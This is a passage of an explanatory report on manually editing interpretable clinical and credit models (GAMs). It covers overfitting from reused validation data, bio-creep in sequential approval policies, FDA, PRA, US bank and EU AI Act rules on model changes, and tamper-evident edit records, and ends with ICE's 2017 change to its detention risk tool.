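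The method also needs a holdout set that the program did not use for training. If the user loads training cases for feedback, there is no gap to measure.

### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler filter for machine learning competitions. Teams submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public ranking, so they can overfit the cases used for scoring. For example, a team could submit 500 sets of random guesses for 4,000 hidden labels, keep the sets that score above 50% and combine them by majority vote. The combined guesses would match about 58% of those labels and half of any others.

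The Ladder shows a new score only when it beats the contestant's best previous score by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. The contestant therefore can't learn which of the small ups and downs were favorable. In a version that needs no tuning, the margin is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases and $s$ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case difference in error between the new model and the previous best.

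In the 20-edit example, the margin is 0.14 points, so an edit must correct at least eight more predictions than it spoils. About 16% of useless edits would pass by chance, or three of the 20 instead of nine, and the false gain would fall from 1.1 points to 0.7. Doubling the margin would cut the false gain to about 0.1, but an edit would then have to correct at least 33 of the 50 predictions it changes, and many useful edits would fail.

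The filter removes less than half of the false gain because hand edits build on each other. When a contestant submits unrelated random guesses, every new record makes the next one harder to set. But an editor who keeps a lucky edit starts the next attempt from the edited model, so the next useless edit has the same 16% chance of passing.

Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, exploited this weakness. They simulated 120 cases with 1,000 features, none related to the outcome, and used about a third of the cases for the public ranking. In each round they tried adding every remaining feature to the model and kept one that the Ladder reported as an improvement. After ten rounds, the mean squared error on the public cases was about 0.4, whereas a useless model should score about 1 on new cases. They saw the same kind of overfitting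 in data on 628 people from an Alzheimer's disease study after shuffling the outcomes. An automatic tool that suggests edits could try thousands of features, which no one would do by hand.

Their remedy is to release a blurred score, averaged over random resamples of the public cases. Using fewer resamples hides more but gives honest users a less precise score. Sharing the data among several people also weakens the Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases needed for a given precision grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a team of editors with separate accounts would need more validation data than one editor.

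Blum and Hardt prove a guarantee that covers any strategy, including edits stacked on earlier ones. With the best choice of margin, the error is at most proportional to $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ validation cases. With 20 edits and 5,000 cases, this bound is about 13 percentage points, ignoring a constant factor, so it offers no practical protection to someone adjusting a few bins.

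The Ladder has another drawback, which matters more in a hospital than in a contest. The display stays the same whether an edit does nothing or badly damages the model. Live feedback is mainly useful for catching accidents, and the Ladder would hide them. An editing tool could avoid this by also raising an alarm for any large fall in performance, though each alarm would reveal a little about the validation data.

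### Evidence that reused test sets often hold up

These experiments mostly involve analysts who set out to overfit, or who behave as if they had. Ordinary users may do much less damage. Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle calculates public scores on one part of the test data and bases the final ranking on a private part, which contestants can't query. If contestants had overfitted the public part, their public scores should have been better than their private ones.

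In most contests, scores on the public and private test sets agreed closely. The highest-scoring submissions showed some signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most contests with larger gaps had an identifiable flaw. In one, the organizers had divided brain recordings by person rather than at random. Others had public sets of only 209 and 400 cases. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test data makes machine learning more reliable, and suggest that differences between populations may be a more pressing problem.

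Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) offer a partial explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. They compared 66 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Models with the same accuracy but independent mistakes would have matched on only 62%. Similar models tend to score too high or too low together, so testing 100 of them gives far fewer than 100 separate chances of a misleading score.

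Individual contestants can still overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics contest with nearly 2,000 participants, in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth on the private data. Adjusting settings this way is closer to editing by live feedback than building a new model is.

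Papers from 2025 and 2026 differ in how much they stress the risk of overfitting to reported scores. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls the lack of overfitting in practice a deep surprise and stresses that public and private scores rank models similarly. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which reviews 15 years of contests, gives examples of large gaps between public and private scores and concludes that contestants can easily overfit the public ranking. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes repeated score reports as a slow leak of information. It cites the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles. The organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024, and acknowledged the risk.

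These findings are compatible because inflating every contestant's score by half a point leaves the ranking unchanged. But an editor is comparing nearly identical versions of a model, and half a point can change which one looks better.

### Small clinical datasets

The reassuring evidence applies poorly to hand-edited clinical models, mainly because their validation sets are smaller. Mania and colleagues used 50,000 test images. By a standard calculation, that is enough to measure the accuracy of more than 257,000 models to within one percentage point, provided nobody chooses the models based on earlier results. With 5,000 cases and a similar accuracy of about 76%, there is a 10% chance that the measured accuracy of even a single model chosen in advance is off by more than one point.

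An overfitting effect of less than one point is small compared with the differences between competing models, but large compared with the effect of most hand edits, such as the edit for patients over 100.

Edits can fit the validation data even when the edited GAM agrees with the original on nearly every case. That agreement limits how far the score can drift, but the editor decides whether to keep an edit based on the few cases where the two versions differ. In the 20-edit example, the final model would still agree with the original on about 91% of cases, and all of its apparent gain would be false.

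Each look at GAM Changer's metrics also reveals more than a Kaggle score, which is one number for the whole public test set. GAM Changer can show the confusion matrix for just the patients in the edited bins, so an editor can move one part of a curve until two particular patients are classified correctly.

Clinical editors, however, may make far fewer choices than contestants, and for better reasons. The sepsis team made its edits to match medical knowledge, and the pneumonia team kept its change for patients over 100 even though accuracy fell. A score can't cause overfitting if the editor would have made the same edit regardless. But people can underestimate how much a score affects them, as the movie study showed.

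The most useful precaution for a small dataset is therefore to decide the range, direction and size of an edit before looking at its score, and to use the score only to check for accidents. A team that wants to choose between versions by score should count every version it tried, including those it undid. GAM Changer's history shows only committed edits, so a reviewer who sees nine successful edits can't tell whether the editor tried nine or 90. If each edit changes 1% of predictions in 5,000 cases, luck would account for about half a percentage point of accuracy with nine tries and could account for about five points with 90.

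## Approving a series of edits

A reviewer who checks every edit to a model and approves only those that do little harm can still end up with a much worse model. The pneumonia edit for patients over 100 lowered accuracy by 0.0004. Twenty-five edits with the same effect would lower it by one percentage point, even though nobody had approved a loss of that size.

### How small losses add up

Reviewers can't sensibly demand that every edit raise measured performance, because some good repairs lower it. They can instead set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they are willing to accept. The idea comes from drug trials, in which a company may only need to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If $m$ is a measure such as sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the model detects, and $\epsilon$ is the margin, an edit is acceptable when

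$$m(\text{edited model}) \geq m(\text{reference model}) - \epsilon$$

The reviewer has only a sample of patients, so an edit passes if the confidence interval for its loss excludes losses larger than the margin. With a margin of 0.01, an edit with a measured loss of 0.004 passes if the interval's upper limit is 0.009. An edit with no measured loss fails if the upper limit is 0.015, because the sample is too small to rule out a loss above the margin.

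Suppose a reviewer may approve any edit to a sepsis model that lowers its sensitivity by no more than 0.01 compared with the current version. The model starts at 0.90, and the first approved edit lowers it to 0.89. The reviewer compares the second edit with 0.89 and lets the sensitivity fall to 0.88. After ten such edits, all approved correctly under the rule, the sensitivity is 0.80, and the model misses 200 out of 1,000 children with sepsis instead of 100.

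Reviewing edits to a GAM separately can also miss their combined effect. Suppose a patient has a total score of −0.3, and patients are classified as high-risk above a score of 0, which corresponds to a 50% predicted risk. One editor raises the temperature curve by 0.2 in this patient's range, and another raises the breathing-rate curve by 0.2. If each editor tests only their own edit on the released model, the patient's score rises to −0.1 in both tests and the classification doesn't change. With both edits, the score is 0.1 and the patient is classified as high-risk. A reviewer should therefore test the edits in the combination that the hospital will use.

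### Which version to compare with

The result of a series of reviews depends heavily on the reference model. The table continues the example, with a margin of 0.01 and a model whose sensitivity starts at 0.90. In the last column, a good edit has first raised the sensitivity to 0.95.

| Reference | Lowest value after many small losses | Lowest value the next edit may reach after the rise to 0.95 |
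|---|---|---|
| Original version | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Latest approved version | No limit | 0.94 |
| Every approved version | 0.89 | 0.94 |

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a manufacturer that keeps proposing changes to a model. They use "bio-creep", a term from drug research, for the gradual decline that follows when each new version only has to match the last. In their simulations, a change was acceptable if sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients the model correctly classes as healthy) both stayed within 0.05 of the reference and at least one improved.

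They compared simple policies, such as testing each proposal against the original or the latest version, with two policies that limit the rate of mistaken approvals. The first of these works as follows:

1. It tests each proposal only on data that arrive after the manufacturer has proposed it.
2. It compares the proposal with the approved versions from oldest to newest, and stops at the first comparison that the proposal fails.
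3. It shares out a fixed allowance for mistakes, so that the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps is at most 0.2. If the manufacturer proposes one change per step, an even split gives each proposal an error rate of a little over 0.01, instead of the usual 0.05.
4. When a test drops out of the window, its share of the allowance becomes available again.

The second policy also gives the manufacturer a larger allowance when an approved version proves better than the previous benchmark and replaces it. The allowance depends on the number of new benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could otherwise collect approvals by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions.

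In one simulation, the manufacturer proposed a slightly worse model at each of 200 steps. Each proposal lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, alternating which measure fell. Each change is within the margin on its own, but two in a row leave both measures 0.0125 lower. In another simulation, which lasted 100 steps, the proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternately worsened and improved for ten steps at a time. The table shows the final sensitivity averaged over 50 runs. The figures for specificity are almost the same.

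| Policy | Steady decline | Improvement and decline |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 0.711 |
| Compare with the original | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with the latest version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with all approved versions, limited errors | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| The same, with rewards for improvement | 0.777 | 0.799 |

Comparing each change with the latest version failed in the first simulation, where about nine approvals lowered sensitivity by 7 points. Comparing with the original failed in the second, because the original was so weak that a version could lose much of the later progress and still beat it. That policy approved about 42 changes, many of which made the model worse. Only the two policies that checked all approved versions did well in both simulations.

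Bio-creep could arise through edits like those to the sepsis model, without anyone proposing a plainly worse model. The physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. An edit that follows this preference raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so it meets the rule as long as the loss of specificity is within the margin. A team could make a series of such edits, each acceptable compared with the one before, until the alarm went off for so many healthy children that staff ignored it.

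Stricter approval policies delay improvements when the proposals are good. In a third simulation, the manufacturer retrained the same model on a growing dataset, which usually improved it. All the policies that allowed changes ended with a sensitivity of about 0.95, but some took longer to reach it. Average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.92 under the policy that approved everything, 0.84 under the one that compared proposals with the latest version, and 0.825 under the two stricter policies. In a fourth simulation, where every proposal was 4 points better than the latest approved version on both measures, the corresponding averages were 0.79, 0.77 and about 0.755. The delay would have harmed patients who came early in the period.

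All these results assume that the patients stay the same. When Feng, Emerson and Simon let the relative performance of the models rise and fall over time, the first of the stricter policies approved harmful changes because they looked better when tested. Average sensitivity was 0.687, but would have been 0.712 if nobody had changed the model. The researchers recommend checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using either policy. They also suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling changes in between.

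The margin of 0.05 in the simulations is also much larger than the effect of most hand edits, and smaller margins require a lot of data. Suppose an edit changes 1% of the predictions for sick patients and corrects as many as it spoils. With a margin of 0.01 and a 5% error rate, a reviewer needs about 620 sick patients to have an 80% chance of approving this harmless edit. If one patient in ten is sick, that means 6,200 patients. A margin of 0.001 would keep the total loss from ten approvals to 0.01 but require 100 times as many patients. Setting one margin for the whole series is more practical, but the team has to keep the first release and the best version since, and compare each new version with both.

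Measured losses also include those that a team has accepted on purpose. If early treatment has distorted the recorded outcomes, as in the asthma case, a correct edit uses up part of the margin and can block unrelated later edits. The reviewer could therefore set a separate limit for losses that the editor predicted before making the edit.

### Reusing a test set by answering only yes or no

Waiting for new data before each approval is often impractical. In a 2022 paper on reusing test data, Feng and colleagues consider a reviewer who keeps one test set and tells the developer only whether each change is approved. This severely limits what the developer can learn about the test set, which is also the purpose of the noise in the reusable holdout.

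Even this answer carries some information, because the developer can choose the next edit in response to it. There is one possible first edit. The second may depend on whether the reviewer approved the first, so there are two possible second edits, then four possible third edits, and 512 possible tenth edits. The total for ten tests is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 512 = 2^{10} - 1 = 1023$$

The reviewer will test only ten of the 1,023 possible edits, but can't know in advance which ten. The simplest safe method, called a Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate equally among all of them. An edit's p-value is the probability of seeing evidence at least as favorable as that observed if the edit were unacceptable. To keep the chance of approving even one unacceptable edit below 5%, the reviewer approves an edit only if its p-value is below 0.05/1,023, or about 0.00005.

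If the reviewer instead reported a score with 100 possible values each time, the correction would have to cover about $10^{18}$ possible edits. If the editor chose all ten edits before seeing any answers, it would have to cover only those ten, and the threshold would be 0.005.

To have an 80% chance of approving a good edit, a reviewer using the strict threshold of 0.00005 needs about 3.6 times as many cases as one using 0.05, and about 1.9 times as many as one testing ten edits fixed in advance. This is another reason for a team to plan its edits before testing them.

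Feng and colleagues recover much of the lost power by passing each approved edit's share of the error allowance to later edits. This is safe because the guarantee limits the chance of making at least one mistake. If the approved edit was good, the reviewer hasn't used up its share. If it was bad, the guarantee has already failed, and a second mistake wouldn't count again.

In their simulations, 80% of the recycled share went to the next edit. If that edit failed, 80% of the remainder went to the one after it, and so on. If the reviewer has just approved an edit tested at a threshold of 0.04, the next edit gains 0.032, and if that one fails, the following edit gains 0.0064. Both figures are far above 0.00005. The threshold therefore stays lenient during a run of good edits but quickly becomes strict during a run of failures.

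Two refinements use the similarity between successive versions of a model. The first accounts for how similar the versions tested since the last approval are to one another. The second requires the developer to specify in advance an exact procedure for generating updates. The developer may depart from this plan, but a good version passes more easily when the actual versions are closer to the planned ones.

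The simulation that tests for false approvals closely resembles hand-editing. A developer starts with the best possible model, so every change makes it worse, and has 50 attempts on a test set of 100 cases. Each attempt moves the weight of one irrelevant feature up or down by 0.6. After an approval, the developer keeps moving the same weight in the same direction.

A reviewer who tested every change at an uncorrected threshold of 0.1 approved at least one bad change in 75% of the 400 runs. By the last attempt, this reviewer would have concluded that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when on average it had fallen by 0.025. All the corrected methods kept the chance of a false approval to the intended 10%. A reviewer who answers only yes or no therefore provides little protection unless they also lower the threshold.

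A second simulation measured how many good changes were approved. A developer retrained a model as new cases arrived and could submit 15 versions for testing on 800 cases. After each approval, the next version had to beat the original by an extra 0.01 of AUC.

| Method | Average number of versions approved |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction | 2 |
| With recycling | 4.5 |
| With recycling and similarity between tested versions | 5 |
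| With recycling and a plan made in advance | 5.5 |

The last method ended with an average AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the Bonferroni correction. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive care data, where the model predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead and the test set contained 500 admissions. The differences were smaller there because the model improved quickly at first and then more slowly. In that trial, a version also had to keep its average predicted risk within 5 points of the actual rate, which shows that the yes-or-no answer can cover several requirements at once.

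The developers in these studies retrained whole models, and most of their changes were improvements large enough to measure. An edit that affects 28 patients in 5,000 would almost never pass this kind of test, however good it was, so the method suits a batch of edits better than a single one. The reviewer must also answer only yes or no, because the calculation no longer holds if they add a comment such as "but it was close". Editors still need reasons for a rejection, and the reviewer can draw these from the validation data that editors are already allowed to see.

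### What a second reviewer adds

A second person can judge whether an explanation makes medical sense, or whether a lender's edit serves the lender at the applicants' expense, which statistical tests can't do. A second reviewer is most clearly useful against malicious edits. An editor working alone who wants to lower certain applicants' scores has no reason to heed an on-screen warning. If someone else must approve the edit, the editor has to deceive that person or find an accomplice.

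US bank regulators call this kind of scrutiny "effective challenge". According to the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in April 2026, the people who provide it need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. A junior analyst who reports to the editor might have the expertise but would lack the independence and standing. An outside consultant could be independent but know too little about sepsis to notice that a plateau in the breathing curve is real.

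There seems to be no direct evidence of how often a second person catches a bad edit to a model. The two papers on approval policies simulate statistical rules, and the studies of hand-editing measured what editors did rather than what reviewers caught. The data scientists who edited the loan model disagreed with one another, which suggests that a reviewer would often object to something, though the objections might be wrong.

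An example with invented figures illustrates how much review could help. Suppose 20 of 100 proposed edits are harmful, and a reviewer rejects 70% of the harmful edits and 10% of the good ones. The reviewer approves 6 harmful edits and 72 good ones, so the share of harmful edits falls from 20% to about 8%. If a second reviewer with the same error rates judged the approved edits independently, the share would fall to about 3%, but that reviewer would also reject about seven good edits. In practice, a second reviewer would probably help less, because people who look at the same misleading curve tend to make the same mistake.

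Reviewers can reduce this overlap by judging an edit before they read the editor's explanation, and by looking at individual patients' records as well as the curve. An organization could also test its reviewers by slipping in known harmful edits and removing them before release. If a reviewer catches 15 out of 20, their true detection rate is probably between 51% and 91%. This estimate is imprecise, but the test would still reveal a reviewer who approves nearly everything.

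A written review procedure does not guarantee that people follow it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, reported in slides for its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) that some banks' records of their models contradicted their own policies. For example, a policy might rate every machine learning model as at least medium in complexity, while the bank's inventory listed such models as low. Banks use these ratings to decide how closely to examine a model, so a change to a model rated too low can get too little scrutiny.

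### Rules on changing a model in service

Regulators, like a hospital's own reviewers, can either examine every change, which is slow, or approve a procedure in advance and trust the developer to follow it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows the second approach for medical devices that use AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer's plan contain three parts: the changes it intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of the changes' effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

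Some manual edits would fit such a plan better than others. A manufacturer could state in advance that it will smooth fluctuations in any part of a curve with fewer than a set number of patients, and how it will test the result. But it could hardly have planned to correct the asthma effect before anyone had found it. The plan would also leave the device open to bio-creep if it tested each change only against the latest version.

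British rules for banks deal more directly with human adjustments. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) took effect in May 2024 and applies to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. The PRA distinguishes between changing a model and adjusting its output afterwards. A manual edit to a shape function changes the model. The bank must justify such a change, record it, show which weakness of the model it addresses and have it independently validated. If the change is material, the bank must also compare the model's output before and after it with actual outcomes.

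A post-model adjustment leaves the model alone and changes its result, for instance by adding 10% to predicted losses on a group of loans. For these, the PRA expects banks to:

- explain clearly what weakness the adjustment makes up for
- report results both with and without it
- have it independently reviewed, with more scrutiny for larger adjustments
- decide in advance how to calculate it and when to reduce or remove it
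- consider rebuilding the model if the same weakness keeps needing adjustment.

Several of these would be useful for manual edits in any field. A hospital could calculate the unedited model's score alongside the edited model's, and state what evidence would lead it to withdraw the edit. The last item guards against a long series of repairs, since a model that needs 20 edits to the same curve may need better data instead.

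Rules that apply only to material changes can miss a series of edits that each fall below the limit. At its 2025 roundtable, the PRA described tracking the accumulated effect of non-material changes as a practical way to stop a model drifting without oversight. It also warned that checking performance every six months may be too infrequent for models that update themselves. The PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) left the principles unchanged but clarified that they are not conditions for permission to use an internal model. It also gave firms that receive permission for the first time 12 months to comply.

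On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other U.S. agencies replaced the 2011 guidance for banks on managing models with a looser version. The new version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies say they will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The change also withdrew a 1997 document on how to examine credit-scoring models, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, one of the three agencies.

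The Federal Reserve guidance covers statistical models such as GAMs but excludes generative AI and AI agents. It recommends validating a model before its first use and basing the timing and extent of later validation partly on how often and how much the model changes. Banks that customize a model they have bought should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments. The PRA expects the firms it covers to keep validators and developers in separate reporting lines, but the US agencies consider the quality of a review more important than where the reviewers sit in the organization. A bank following the US guidance could therefore let an editor's close colleague approve an edit, provided the colleague really can object.

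The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for public comments on managing the risks of models, including AI.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. As under the FDA's scheme, a company can therefore reduce its later work by describing likely changes at the start. *Substantial Modification (EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide, gives retraining on new data as an example, but retraining doesn't count if the provider planned for it in the original assessment.

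The rule could apply to organizations that edit models they have bought. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's legal duties. A lender that substantially modifies a purchased credit model by hand might therefore become responsible for the whole model, including curves it didn't change.

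These duties do not apply yet. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) gives the postponed dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). These guidelines could usefully clarify whether ten small edits, none substantial on its own, can together amount to a substantial modification.

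## Recording what was changed, by whom and why

Years after a reviewer approves an edit that flattened part of a curve, an auditor, a court or a new employee may want to know why it was made. By then the editor may have left and the reviewer may have forgotten. The edit record, the stored history of a model's edits, should therefore contain enough detail for a reader to reconstruct and judge each edit without asking anyone.

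### A useful entry and a useless one

The table shows two possible entries for the edit that flattened the dip at 103–104°F in Wang and colleagues' sepsis model. The names, dates and figures in the entries are invented.

| Part of the entry | Useful | Useless |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots | Full copies of the model before and after the edit | None |
| Difference | Temperature, two bins between 103 and 104°F: scores 0.48 and 0.45 become 0.60 | "Temperature curve smoothed" |
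| Author | R. Molina, pediatric emergency physician | "Clinical team" |
| Time | Reason written March 3, 1:40 p.m.; edit made 2:10 p.m. | "March" |
| Reason | Doctors probably wait for fever drugs to work, so treatment comes too late for the model to count it. If so, the dip should shrink when we count treatments over 72 hours. Recount due June 1. | "Improves clinical validity" |
| Data version | Validation file of January 15, 5,000 cases | "Validation data" |
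| Measured effect | 64 children in the range; 5 more alarms at the hospital's 5% threshold, all for children not treated for sepsis. Prediction before the edit: 3 to 8 more alarms | "No loss of accuracy" |
| Rejected attempts | Two: a score of 0.70, and a straight line from 102 to 105°F | None |
| Approver | S. Okafor, from another department, with comments | "Approved" |

The useless entry could refer to any of the three places where the team edited the temperature curve, even if every statement in it is true. With the useful entry, a stranger can check the arithmetic (raising a score from 0.48 to 0.60 multiplies the odds by $e^{0.12}$, or about 1.13), run both versions on the same cases and find out whether anyone did the recount.

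Storing the difference between two snapshots is useful even though a program can compute it, because a reader who opens a file with thousands of numbers needs to know where to look. Storing only the differences is fragile, because rebuilding the twentieth version means repeating every earlier edit without a mistake. Snapshots of a GAM are also small. With the settings that Wang and colleagues used, the pneumonia model has at most 256 bins for each of its 19 continuous features and 32 × 32 for each of ten pairwise terms. Together with the categorical features, that is about 15,000 numbers, or 120 kilobytes, so 100 snapshots would take up 12 megabytes.

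The data version matters because hospitals correct and delete patient records. Without it, someone who reruns the test and gets seven extra alarms instead of the five listed in the entry can't tell whether the validation file changed or the editor made a mistake. The count of rejected attempts matters because the more edits someone tries, the more likely one is to score well by chance.

Software can fill in every part of the entry except the reason, the prediction and the approver's comments, which makes an edit harder to disguise. Suppose a lender's employee sets the scores of four neighboring bins, with 100 applicants each, to 0.10 and gives the reason as "smoothing". The scores were 0.30, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.15. Ordinary smoothing would pull them toward their average of 0.225 and leave that average roughly the same. The employee's edit also makes the curve smooth, but it lowers the average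 by 0.125. If the software calculates that figure for every edit, a reader can see that smoothing does not explain the drop.

### What GAM Changer stores

GAM Changer calls each saved edit a commit, a term from Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code. Each commit has a unique identifier as well as the snapshot, time and message. The tool drafts the message, describing the edit, and the editor can replace or extend the draft. When the editor saves the model, the tool saves the history with it.

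A commit therefore records the snapshot and the time, and has a place for the reason. Edits that the user discards never become commits. Commits also have no separate place for the author, the data version, the measured effect or the approver. One of the seven data scientists who tried the tool partly made up for this by adding a name and a type of change to the end of each commit message, as their company's programmers do. Another saw the history as a reference for writing the documentation that auditors review.

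An automatic message can describe an edit but not the reason for it. The two data scientists who raised the loan model's scores for applicants with little debt had different reasons, but the tool would have described both edits in much the same words. If an editor leaves the automatic message in place, a reviewer in a hurry may not notice that the reason is missing, because the message box isn't empty. A better design would keep the automatic description fixed and put an empty box for the reason beside it.

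Editors must confirm every edit before saving, which gives them a second look at each change and could catch a slip such as dragging the wrong bin. Wang and colleagues did not measure how many mistakes this catches. The same person makes and confirms the edits, and someone with 20 edits to confirm can click through them without looking.

### Hash chains and signatures

Anyone who can open the file that holds a record can change it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 64 characters long. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and a good hash function makes it impractical to find another file with the same one. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it:

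$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is entry $i$, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, $\Vert$ joins the two, and $H$ is the hash function.

Suppose a record has 40 entries and someone rewrites the reason in entry 12. The fingerprint of entry 12 no longer matches its contents. If the person corrects that fingerprint, the one for entry 13 no longer matches, and so on to the end. A computer can recalculate all 29 fingerprints in a fraction of a second, so someone who controls the whole file can hide the change unless an outsider, such as an auditor, already holds the latest fingerprint. The rewritten chain would end in a different fingerprint from the auditor's. If the hospital sends the auditor the latest fingerprint every Friday, nobody can secretly rewrite anything older than a week.

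To tie an entry to a person, the editor signs it digitally with a private key, a secret number, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this entry. If five colleagues share a login that holds the key, any of them could have signed. An approver's signature also doesn't prove that the approver read the entry.

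Neither method can show that a stated reason is true, but chains can help establish when someone wrote it. An editor who sends the auditor a fingerprint of the reason before opening the performance panel can't later replace the reason with one that fits the results better.

A chain also can't reveal an edit that nobody entered, although it does break if someone removes an old entry. To catch unrecorded edits, a hospital can compare the fingerprint of the model in service with that of the last approved snapshot. The server could do this whenever it loads the model and block any version that doesn't match. Someone who can alter both the model and the server's check could still bypass it, so different people should control them.

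### Whether giving a reason changes what people do

A record might improve edits even if nobody reads it, by making editors think first. Paul Goodwin tested a version of this idea in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000). Earlier research had found that people make unnecessary changes to reliable statistical forecasts and ignore forecasts that would be a good starting point. Goodwin's experiment tried three remedies:

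- making the statistical forecast the default, so that people had to request a change explicitly
- requiring people to record a reason for any change
- asking people for an adjustment to the forecast instead of a new forecast.

Requiring a request or a reason led people to use the statistical forecasts better and improved accuracy. Asking for an adjustment was less successful.

The explicit request worked without anyone writing a reason, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from the extra step itself. If so, requiring a reason could prevent some idle tweaks to a model even when the reasons are poor, but it could also discourage good edits. An extra step is useful when the starting point is reliable. The pneumonia model's asthma term was dangerous, and discouraging the physicians from changing it would have done harm.

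*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) offers a second piece of evidence, citing a study by Mummolo of a rule that required New York police officers to write more documentation for street stops. Officers then made fewer stops, and a larger share of their searches turned up contraband. They seem to have dropped mainly the stops with weak grounds. Ideally, requiring editors to document their changes would likewise deter mainly poorly justified edits.

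Requiring people to explain their edits doesn't guarantee useful explanations. In 2022, Yingchen Tian and colleagues checked whether almost 1,600 commit messages from five busy open-source projects explained what had changed and why. They judged that about 44% could be improved. These projects depend on strangers understanding one another's changes, so the records may well be worse at a hospital where three people edit a model.

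Changes to published AI models often go undocumented. In 2024, Adekunle Ajibode and colleagues studied 52,227 language models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. About 41% of changes to the models' parameter files were mentioned in neither the version name nor the documentation. A user who kept the old file's fingerprint could detect such a change but would not know why it was made.

### Two legal duties to keep logs

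US rules on electronic records come close to requiring an edit record in some companies. Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11) applies to electronic records that companies must keep under FDA rules. It requires a secure audit trail in which the computer records the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier information. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself and let the FDA inspect and copy it. An electronically signed record must include the signer's name, the time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

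If a manufacturer kept the sepsis model's edit history as one of these required records, a message box that overwrites the old message would be a problem because it obscures earlier information. The audit-trail rule doesn't require a reason for a change, although the FDA's separate rules for laboratory studies do when someone changes an automated data entry. In 2003 the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's audit-trail requirement but would continue to enforce the other rules that require companies to keep records.

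Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, "Record-keeping", requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot situations in which the system could become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification, monitor it after it goes on the market, and oversee its use. The article does not list the author of a change, the reason for it or the approver among the things to log. A log could therefore include every prediction the sepsis model makes without showing who flattened its temperature curve.

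Other parts of the Act fill some of this gap. The technical documentation must describe relevant changes the provider makes during the system's lifetime, and the provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Providers have to keep the automatic logs for only six months, unless another law requires longer. More than six months can easily pass before anyone questions an edit, so an organization should keep its edit record for as long as it keeps the documentation.

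### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses the Risk Classification Assessment program when it decides whether to detain someone during deportation proceedings. The program rates the person's risk of fleeing and danger to the public, and combines the two into a recommendation. An officer agrees or disagrees with it, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Officials wrote the program's rules instead of fitting a model to data, but changing those rules works like manually editing a model because it affects every later case.

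On June 5, 2017, ICE removed the program's ability to recommend release. The agency kept a record of the change in slides dated June 1, which ICE (2018) released to BuzzFeed News. In the slides, staff explained that the update would bring the program into line with two executive orders President Trump had signed in January. They also counted the rules that led to each recommendation.

| Recommendation | Rules before | Rules after |
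|---|---|---|
| Release | 6 | 0 |
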